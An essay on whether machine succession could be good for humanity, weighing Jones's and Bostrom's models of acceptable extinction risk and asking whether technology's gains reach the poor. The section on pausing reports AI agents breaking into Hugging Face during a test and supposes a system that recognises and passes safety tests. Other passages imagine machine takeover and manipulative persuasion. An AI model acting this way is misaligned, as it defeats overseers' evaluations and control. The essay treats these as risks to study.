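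Further-loss theorists would object to the quiet ending too. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Some of these theorists mourn the happy lives that would never be lived, and others the unfinished projects, such as a complete science, or the loss of friendship, music and jokes. Machines might make up for some of these losses, for example by finishing physics, but it is less clear that they could continue human friendship.

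Most pro-extinctionists would condemn machines killing humanity as strongly as anyone else would. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. Some environmentalists favour a world without humans for the sake of other species, so they would have little reason to welcome a superintelligence that burned the forests for fuel.

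People who want to prevent human extinction may want different things, because they may define humanity differently. Bostrom defined it in 2013 as "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that definition, humanity would survive even if intelligent machines killed every human, because the machines would count as humanity.

### The three views in three worlds

Suppose there are three worlds in which humans are gone and machines from Earth are settling the galaxy. In the peaceful world, people had fewer and fewer children, everyone lived a full life, and the machines are conscious and flourishing. In the conquered world, the same machines killed everyone. In the empty world, people also declined peacefully, but the machines feel nothing. Bostrom called such a society a "Disneyland without children" because nobody is there to enjoy its marvels.

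| View | Peaceful world | Conquered world | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | No loss | Terrible, because of the killing | No loss |
| **Further loss, counting happy lives** | Little or no loss, and perhaps a gain | Billions die, but most of the future's value survives | Almost everything is lost |
| **Further loss, counting human culture** | A loss, unless the machines continue the culture | The same, and the killing as well | A loss, since nobody appreciates whatever continues |
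| **Pro-extinctionist, following Benatar** | Human suffering ends, but machines may suffer | The same, after a great wrong | The best of the three |

Benatar's argument applies to anything that can suffer, so it implies that an empty world would be better than one with conscious machines. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On his view, creating a conscious machine would therefore be a harm, just as creating a child would be.

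On equivalence views, neither the peaceful world nor the empty one involves a loss. Equivalence theorists can say that joyful machines have good lives, but they must also say that the absence of these machines from the empty world makes human extinction no worse, which many people will find hard to believe.

A view that only adds up happy lives has the opposite problem. By Bostrom's lower estimate, the region around the Milky Way could hold 10²³ people, and the eight billion alive today are less than one ten-trillionth of that. Someone who cared only about the total would prefer the conquered world to the peaceful one if conquest led to even one ten-trillionth more happy lives. People who count future lives can avoid this conclusion by also holding that killing is wrong even when it would raise the total.

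### Consent

The conquered world differs from the peaceful one only in the killing, which makes it worse on every view in the table. But humanity could die out voluntarily only if almost everyone agreed to it. Estimates of the smallest human population with enough genetic diversity to survive run from about 150 people to 40,000, so a few tens of thousands out of eight billion could keep the species going if they wanted descendants and could live together. Near-universal agreement to die out would be reason to suspect pressure or deception, especially if a superintelligence skilled at persuasion had made the case.

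Sutton's own first premise is that nobody speaks for humanity, so no company or government could consent to succession on everyone's behalf.

### Consciousness

Something is conscious if it has experiences. The peaceful world and the empty one differ in whether the machines are conscious, and this difference matters most to people who judge a future by how many happy lives it contains.

Minsky dismissed philosophers who denied that machines could feel, because he thought they were assuming "some magical spark" that nobody could detect. He wrote that if a machine got around obstacles as flexibly as a person does, people would certainly think it was conscious. They might think so and be wrong, because a language model that has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

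Barnett offers better evidence. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and in humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If it arose more than once in such different brains, it may not be a rare accident. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, not by what it is made of. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that something becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its parts at once, and a computer could do that too. This is a reasonable case for taking machine consciousness seriously, but octopuses and humans both have living nerve cells, so the example can't show that computer chips would be enough.

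Barnett also doubts that alignment would do much to prevent a world of machines that feel nothing. Companies would build conscious machines if they could do the work more cheaply, he argues, and he expects the costs to be similar whether or not the machines share human aims. He may be right about the early decisions. But if people stayed in control and later found that their machines felt nothing, they could change course, while unconscious machines with other aims would have no reason to.

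Consciousness alone may not be enough either. One guest interviewed by Qureshi and Wiblin of 80,000 Hours imagined an organism fixed to the sea floor, with no thoughts or emotions, whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness. He was inclined to say that what happens to it doesn't matter morally. A galaxy of such minds would hardly be better than the empty world. A superintelligence might also create minds that suffer, which would be worse, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to control its workers.

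Some philosophers think a civilisation could be valuable without feeling anything, because what matters is whether beings get what they want. On that view, a world of unfeeling machines might not be much of a loss, provided the machines have genuine wants and satisfy them.

### Human values and the human species

Conscious machines could be happy doing things that people consider pointless. Barnett imagines a civilisation that takes satisfaction in making paperclips. He doesn't think wanting a paperclip is much less worthy than wanting a luxury watch, and satisfying either desire can make someone's life better. He also expects unaligned AIs to have less alien aims than the paperclip example suggests, because they will have learned from human writing.

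Whether this is enough depends on what makes a life good. A civilisation of machines that felt bliss while making paperclips would be a very good outcome if only pleasure counts. But if friendship, knowledge and beauty also count, the machines could be happy and still miss most of the value they could have achieved. MacAskill has the same worry about human civilisation.

Keeping humans in charge would not preserve today's values either. An article from Forethought, which defends handing decisions to AIs that pursue what is truly good, points out that human values will shift dramatically over long periods. That weakens the objection that machines replacing us would have different values from ours. But people who change their minds can debate the change and sometimes reverse it, which they could no longer do if machines replaced them.

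Barnett calls it speciesist to care about preserving the human species over and above the lives of individual people. He thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests a way to defend concern for the species without ranking humans above other beings, on the grounds that valuing something partly means wanting it to last. Someone can mourn a dying language without thinking it better than other languages, even if its last speakers' grandchildren live happily speaking another one.

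This defence protects human ways of life more than human biology. Few people would grieve for *Homo sapiens* if our descendants slowly evolved into a new species that still sang and told jokes. But most people would feel that something had gone badly wrong if our descendants became cruel and incurious, even if they kept human bodies. Species membership by itself therefore seems to matter little once we account for consciousness, values and a shared history.

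### Do possible people count?

The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people would live if humanity survived on Earth for another 10 million years at its 1983 size. Preventing those lives would be an enormous loss on an impersonal view, but no loss on a person-affecting view, because people who never exist cannot miss anything.

The philosopher Jan Narveson defended the second answer. He thought morality is about making people happy, but gives nobody a duty to create happy people. Most people likewise think that a couple who decide against having children do no wrong, even if their child would have had a wonderful life. On the simplest impersonal view, which adds up everyone's happiness, their decision is a loss comparable to an early death.

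That simple form also has the awkward result that a huge population with lives barely worth living can count as better than a smaller one with superb lives. If a superb life is worth 100 units of happiness and a life barely worth living is worth 1, ten billion superb lives add up to one trillion units, while two trillion lives barely worth living add up to two trillion. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It is an especially practical problem for a machine civilisation, which could make trillions of copies of minds that need few resources to run.

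But nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony, so the suffering of possible people seems to count. Those who agree with Narveson then have to explain why possible people's happiness doesn't count too.

Parfit described a further difficulty for a strict person-affecting view. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste that will leak in 300 years. The project changes where people live and whom they marry, so everyone the leak affects would otherwise never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, none of them is worse off than if the waste had never been buried. The view therefore gives no grounds for objecting to the leak, though it seems plainly wrong.

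Neutrality about new people can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose adding a person with a decent life leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person with a superb life. The two resulting worlds must then be equally good, but the superb life is better for the person who lives it. Defenders of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by saying that the original world is neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as the others, but this leaves them unable to rank many choices.

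Every theory on either side has serious problems. A moderate position gives possible people some weight, but less than people who exist. This avoids the most extreme results, though it is hard to say how much weight is right.

Expansion is worth far more if people who could exist in the future, but might not, count morally. If all happy lives count equally, it would hardly matter whether the settlers were humans or machines. Someone who cares mainly about continuing human culture would want some expansion as insurance against disaster, but settling a billionth galaxy would add little.

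Counting possible people also gives a much clearer reason to save humanity from an asteroid than from conscious machines. Parfit thought the death of the last 1% of humanity would be far worse than the death of the other 99%, because it would end civilisation's future. Barnett points out that an AI that killed everyone might leave a civilisation behind, so much less of that future might be lost, though billions of people would still die.

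### What "good for humanity" can mean

In its narrowest sense, "good for humanity" means good for the people who exist. The peaceful world could pass this test because its last generations might live long and happy lives, but the conquered world fails it completely.

"Good for humanity" can also mean that humanity continues, either as a species or as a culture that other beings carry on. The peaceful world would not be good for humanity if the species has to survive, but it could be if only the culture does. Sutton and Chu appeal to something broader, the value of the whole universe. An outcome could be good in that sense without being good for humanity, just as a forest might be better off after the last people moved away. Sutton and Chu would do better to call succession good for the universe and defend that claim directly.

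These meanings conflict less than they appear to in the debate, because a machine civilisation could exist without humans disappearing. People could keep the Sun and nearby stars while machines settled the rest of the reachable universe. Forethought describes a similar deal, in which current human values govern the region around us and AIs use distant space to create as much value as possible. Even someone who cares only about the total amount of value would lose almost nothing by leaving people one star. Sutton may be right that designed minds would be a great achievement, but that is no reason to accept human extinction.

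## How much risk of extinction would the gains justify?

Someone can regard human extinction as a disaster and still think superintelligence is worth some risk of it, just as a patient may accept a dangerous operation. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both calculated how much risk would be worth taking. Their answers range from almost none to 97%, depending mainly on what they assume people would gain and whose gains count.

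### Why rich people should gamble little for more growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow at a rate g but brings a probability δ of extinction each year society runs it. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI and then keeps the income it has reached. Its chance of surviving is e^(−δT).

The best choice of T depends on how much extra income improves people's lives. Jones starts with log utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Let u be the value of a year of life at today's living standards. After T years of rapid growth, a year of life is worth u + gT. Running the AI a little longer adds wellbeing at the rate g, but risks losing everything at the rate δ. Society should therefore stop when

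g = δ(u + gT), which gives T = 1/δ − u/g.

Jones calculates u by assuming that Americans value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at roughly $10 million. That is about $250,000 a year, or six times the average American's annual consumption, so u is 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving.

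This result is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, society should never turn the AI on, because the first year would bring a gain of 0.10 and an expected loss of 0.12 (2% of 6). Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so his model does not show that a one-in-three chance of extinction would be acceptable in practice.

The answer also changes if extra consumption loses its value faster. Economists measure this with γ, which is 1 for log utility. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people get. Society should then run the AI for only about 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and leaves a 96% chance of survival. Jones (2025) explains in slides that people who are already rich need more years to enjoy what they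 have, not "a 4th flat screen TV".

Poorer people have more to gain. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run the AI for about five years even at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, while the average American would not want to run it at all.

### Longer lives raise the limit

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. He also considers a singularity that makes consumption infinite, and an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

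| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With exactly log utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to prefer the lower rows. When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of that improvement.

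Medical advances that lengthen lives would justify a much larger gamble than greater wealth would, because their value isn't capped in the same way. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year, on top of a 1% annual chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which by itself justifies a 25% risk of extinction (1 − 1.5/2).

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

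Even if a gamble is worth taking, people may want to pay to improve the odds. Valuing a life at $10 million implies that an average American would give up $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses this to estimate what society should spend.

Jones assumes that AI brings a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade, that money could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of what can be eliminated. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output every year for ten years, or about $5 trillion a year at today's level. That is far more than the $100 billion he finds easy to justify, and it would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%.

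Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For example, if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, spending nothing would be best.

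These figures leave out future generations. If society also cared about one future generation the size of today's population, the 15.8% would rise to 29.5%. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. This shows that people will accept large economic losses to avoid a fairly small chance of death, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

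### How Bostrom reaches 97%

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom (2026) replies in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure what kills most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, not to Russian roulette.

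His simplest model counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live. Let L₀ be their average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, L₁ what it would be if superintelligence went well, and x the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x)L₁ > L₀, or x < 1 − L₀/L₁.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the age of a typical living person. For L₁, he supposes medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year. If that chance never rose, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

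The figure depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If AI medicine raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. The figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes an ordinary remaining life worth about 18 years and a 1,400-year one about 33, which lowers the break-even risk to 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 72%.

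### When waiting pays

The simple model assumes that people must build superintelligence now or never. If alignment research reduces the danger over time, they could wait. But some people would die during the wait. With 40 years left to live on average, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year.

Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

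t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives the following delays with Bostrom's life expectancies and no discounting.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

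Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If that research is very fast, a short delay is enough to make the danger small, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the many deaths that occur in the meantime.

The launch is still dangerous after the best delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19%. Waiting another year would lower that risk by less than two percentage points, which is no longer enough to make up for a year of ordinary deaths.

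Discounting can lengthen or shorten the delay. In the same example, a 3% discount rate lengthens it from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the distant years people hope to gain count for less. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the same rate shortens the delay from 9.2 years to 6.7, because impatient people don't want to postpone the better life. Bostrom also allows for people who value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years, and this caution favours somewhat longer delays.

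### Giving priority to the worst-off

An 85-year-old and a 20-year-old would benefit from different launch dates. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with five years left to live would do best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left would do best with a wait of about 13 years.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old or ill may not live to see a later one, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose. He also considers the opposite view, that a life is full after about 70 years and further years add little. On that view, the young have the most at stake and society should wait longer.

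He rejects this view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, in one study, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but not that they would accept a large risk to everyone else.

### Moving fast and then pausing

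Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they use it widely. Before that system exists, alignment researchers have to work with weaker ones. Once they can study it, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In most of his examples, the best pause at this stage lasts from a few months to a few years.

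In some of them, it is even worth speeding up the earlier work to reach this stage sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Using safety tests to decide when to launch could work better than fixing a date in advance. Developers would launch sooner if a system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. But the tests in Bostrom's model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

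The advice works only if researchers can study a dangerous system without letting it do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any wide release, so a pause before release may not be safe. A dangerous system might also recognise the tests, pass them and be released. If either problem is serious, rushing to build the system could shorten the period before it exists, when research is safest.

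Bostrom also worries about how a pause might be carried out. A premature pause might discredit later ones, and a national ban might push the work into military programmes or less careful countries. An international ban could become permanent. He prefers that a leading developer use part of its lead to pause for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading developers are only a few months apart, which may be too little time if the risk is high.

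Jones doesn't include the option of waiting in his gamble, though he acknowledges that delaying until the danger falls might be best. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, allows for pauses. Houlden corrected an error in his code in August 2025 and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

### If only half of people get the longer lives

Bostrom's average doesn't show who gets the extra years. Suppose a successful launch gives half of people a remaining life expectancy of 1,400 years and leaves the other half with 40. The following calculation applies his simple model to each group separately.

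| Risk of extinction | Expected years, included half | Expected years, excluded half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 1,120 | 32 | 576 |
| 50% | 700 | 20 | 360 |
| 90% | 140 | 4 | 72 |

The average break-even risk is 1 − 40/720, or about 94%, only slightly lower than when everyone benefits. But any risk above zero lowers the life expectancy of the excluded half. At a 20% risk, they lose eight years of expected life so that others can live for centuries. Even if only one person in a hundred got the longer life, a risk of up to 25% would still raise average life expectancy.

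Each person might still accept the gamble if nobody knew which half they would be in, but people often know roughly where they stand. Those who can't afford existing medicines have good reason to expect to wait longest for new ones. This weakens Bostrom's argument from the worst-off, which assumes that the poor and the sick would receive the treatments. If they didn't, giving them priority would favour waiting, or at least securing their access first.

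The excluded half could still gain in other ways, such as through cheaper goods. But in Jones's model, higher consumption alone justifies only a small risk for people who are already comfortable.

### Death might not be the worst outcome

Some critics object that Bostrom treats immediate death as the worst possible outcome of superintelligence. A few people who controlled it might keep everyone else in servitude, and the medicine that extended good lives could also prolong miserable ones. If 1,400 years of misery are as bad as 1,400 good years are good, a launch would be worthwhile only if the good outcome were at least about three percentage points more likely than the miserable one, whatever the chance of extinction. With a 40% chance of each and a 20% chance of extinction, a launch would be worthwhile under Bostrom's original rule but not under the revised one.

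Critics also question whether superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing, or people might preserve their brains in the hope that someone could revive them later. Bostrom agrees that such advances would justify waiting longer. He writes that if we could expect age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. But he notes that progress against ageing has been slow and that almost nobody pays for brain preservation.

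He does not estimate how likely these advances are, which is a gap in the argument. They could have a large effect even without a cure for ageing. If medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay would rise from about 9 years to 15 in the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

Another objection is that the arithmetic leaves out whether anyone survives to have children. In Bostrom's simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet that plan would at least leave survivors, while the gamble would probably leave nobody.

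Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not when a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. This defence is fair, but it means the 97% figure alone can't justify a launch. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his work, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of the population dying.

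### Why the impersonal view favours waiting

Bostrom's new advice seems to contradict his 2003 argument that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He based the earlier argument on the impersonal view and bases the new advice on the person-affecting view, under which a 40-year delay could eliminate most of what people hoped to gain.

Adapting the timing model to the impersonal view means measuring the yearly loss from waiting as the fraction of humanity's future that disappears, rather than the 2.5% of people who die. Toby Ord estimates that about one in 5 billion reachable galaxies moves out of range each year. If that were the only loss, and the risk from AI started at 50% and kept falling by 10% a year, the best delay would be about 184 years instead of 9.4, and the remaining risk would be about two in a billion.

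Other dangers shorten the best delay. If they had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them, it would be best to wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI had fallen below 1%. That is still a much longer and safer delay than the one Bostrom finds best for existing people.

This advice holds only if people can wait. If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never build it, someone who counted future lives might accept an enormous risk, provided that superintelligence was the only way to settle other galaxies. The impersonal view therefore supports delay much more clearly than a permanent ban.

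One of Jones's results seems to point the other way. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only raises consumption, but rises above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, even with γ at 2 or 3. This is because longer lives would benefit every later generation and make the population larger. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, so someone who judges outcomes by total happiness would accept a 50% risk. But Jones's comparison assumes that a society without AI would never achieve those longer lives. If it could extend life another way within a few centuries, most of the benefit to future generations would not depend on taking the risk.

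Most people's concerns probably lie between the two views, and even modest concern for future generations can justify waiting long enough to reduce the risk considerably. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own expected years for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

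### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of publishing a case for acceleration while keeping a way to disown it. Bostrom says that he is examining only the interests of existing people and that his models don't support any particular policy. Häggström thinks that a researcher is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if policymakers may act on it before the rest of the analysis appears.

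Häggström also objects that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would lengthen or improve their lives. People may want their children to have a future, or humanity to continue after them. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but argues that it largely cancels out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. This argument doesn't address concern for people not yet born.

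In online replies to critics, Bostrom said that he considers the person-affecting view worth examining but doesn't endorse it as the whole truth about ethics. He also argued that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if all possible future people counted equally. He is probably right, but a government can give future people less weight and still care whether there will be any.

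The comparison with surgery also raises the problem of consent, because a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. This would prevent a few executives from taking the gamble for everyone, but it would not protect a minority who expected to be left out, since a majority could vote for longer lives for themselves and impose the risk on everyone else. Consent would be fairer if the vote also settled who would receive the treatments.

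### What the public thinks of the gamble

Häggström guesses that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would think the question absurd. He gives no survey evidence for this. Opinion polls offer some clues, but they mostly measure people's hopes and fears about AI, not how much risk they would accept.

An older US poll by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 48% of people expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm. Only 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Even so, more people supported measures to restrain some kinds of AI than opposed them. Many people evidently expect AI to be good overall but still want more caution.

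After technology leaders called for a six-month pause in 2023, YouGov found that 62% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 or over. The age groups differed more in how worried they were than in how likely they considered extinction. This fits Bostrom's claim that older people have less to lose, though they might also worry less for other reasons. Both polls came well before the incidents of 2026.

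Estimates of the danger, like those of the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, don't show how much risk people would accept. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closer because it includes a question on whether society should accelerate AI, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. But someone might choose to slow down because they fear losing their job, or to accelerate because they think the danger is negligible. To test this directly, researchers would have to tell people the chance of extinction, the likely gains and who would receive them, and then ask whether they would go ahead.

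## Do the gains of new technology reach the poor?

Bostrom's argument from the worst-off depends on poor and sick people receiving the treatments a superintelligence invented. Past inventions offer some evidence on whether they would. A new technology can give people a better or cheaper tool, raise what they earn, or raise the value of what they own. The tools have spread much more widely than the gains in earnings or wealth.

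### How little inventors keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. An invention that cuts costs raises profits at first, but competitors copy it and prices fall. Nordhaus compared productivity with profits in American nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that companies initially captured about 7% of a gain, and that competition then reduced the extra profit by about a fifth each year.

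He counted only profits above the normal return on investment, so the owners of capital may have gained more than 2.2%. Most of the rest went to customers, and rich customers buy more than poor ones. The estimate is good evidence that most of the value inventors create goes to other people, but it doesn't show how much reaches the poor.

The long fall in poverty suggests that much of the gain from new technology eventually reaches the poor. Economic historians estimate that about three quarters of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, compared with about a tenth today. This would have been impossible without modern farming, industry and medicine. But it took two centuries, and technology was not the only cause. Much of the recent progress came in China after its government reformed the economy, while the number of extremely poor people in sub-Saharan Africa grew.

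Vaccines are a good example of a technology that helps people who can pay almost nothing. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that vaccination had prevented 154 million deaths in 50 years, most of them among children under five. Governments and donors paid for most of these vaccines, so poor families could benefit too. But when supplies were short, poor countries had to wait. At the end of 2021, a year after rich countries began vaccinating against COVID-19, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

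Mobile phones, which spread mainly through the market, also raised some poor people's incomes. In *The Digital Provide*, Robert Jensen (2007) studied fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as phone coverage spread along the coast in stages. Fishermen who could call ahead stopped landing fish where there were too few buyers. Their profits rose by about 8%, and the price of fish fell by about 4%. The phones helped both fishermen and consumers because the fishermen still had something to sell.

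### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

Workers in Britain, the first industrial economy, waited about two generations for a large rise in wages, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The paper compares estimates of output per worker with an index of earnings adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Workers as a class had nearly caught up by 1900, after everyone who started work in 1780 had died. Over the whole 120 years, real wages grew to about 2.5 times their starting level and output per worker to about 2.8 times.

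Allen attributes the delay to a shortage of capital. The new technology needed factories and machines, so the return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%. In his account, these higher profits increased inequality but also funded investment, because capitalists saved much of their income. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the technology, so wages began to rise along with output.

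Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this account. Using newer estimates of British output, he finds that output per worker rose 15.9% between 1770 and 1820, while real earnings rose 11.6%. The gap then widened but was small again by 1850. Allen's figures imply that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, but Crafts calculates that it rose to 60.2%. He finds that the share going to profits also rose, while the share going to landowners' rents fell.

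Workers' share of income can hold steady while their living standards lag, because workers also buy things they don't make. Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sells for 10 shillings, and receives 6. A new loom doubles her output, and competition halves the price of cloth. Her week's cloth still sells for 10 shillings and she still receives 6, so her share stays at 60%. Her wage now buys twice as much cloth but no more bread. If she spends most of it on food, she is hardly better off, and customers receive most of the gain. Many of the customers for British cloth were foreign. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by about 44% relative to the price of imports.

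The wage figures are also uncertain. Humphries and Weisdorf's *Unreal wages?* (2019) uses the pay of workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day labourer worked. Crafts reports that their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840, almost three times as much as the figure Allen quotes. But he doesn't think their series is more reliable than Allen's, and he keeps Allen's.

The slow rise in wages is more impressive given how fast the population was growing. It grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, and Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Crafts has better evidence than Allen on how workers, capitalists and landowners divided national income. But on the earnings series they both use, workers' purchasing power still grew more slowly than output for decades, so the pause was real but milder than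 Allen thought.

### Technologies arrive sooner but poor countries use them less

In 1820, average income in 17 early-industrialising countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere. By 2000 the ratio was 7.2. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) asked how much of this widening came from the way technologies spread. They collected data on 25 inventions, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries.

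The curve that shows how a technology spreads has much the same shape in every country. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and one that levels off lower means people use it less. Comin and Mestieri adjust for the fact that poorer economies buy less of everything, so their measure of use captures the shortfall beyond that.

| Technology | Invented | Average delay before a country adopted it | Average use, relative to Western countries |
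|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Across all 25 technologies, the average delay was 42 years and the average level of use was 47% of the Western level. Delays shrank faster outside the West, so the gap in arrival times narrowed, but the gap in use widened. For each year later that a technology was invented, its use outside the West fell by about 0.5% relative to Western countries, or about 40% over a century. The decline was uneven, as the figures for cars and the internet show. It may have been a single drop around 1860, though a steady decline fits the data better.

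When Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a model of economic growth, it produced about three quarters of the widening in the income gap between 1820 and 2000. They don't try to explain why use stayed low. Poor roads or a lack of credit could have limited it, since bad roads can make a lorry less useful and a business that cannot borrow may buy one machine where it needs ten. Their method gave usable estimates for only 65% of country-technology pairs.

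The figure for mobile phones is probably out of date, because the data come from a collection published in 2009. According to the International Telecommunication Union, developing countries had about 23 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2005 and now have more than 100. This growth is a reason to doubt that light use is permanent. Phones need little other infrastructure, since a mast can serve a village that has no landlines or bank.

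### Who uses AI

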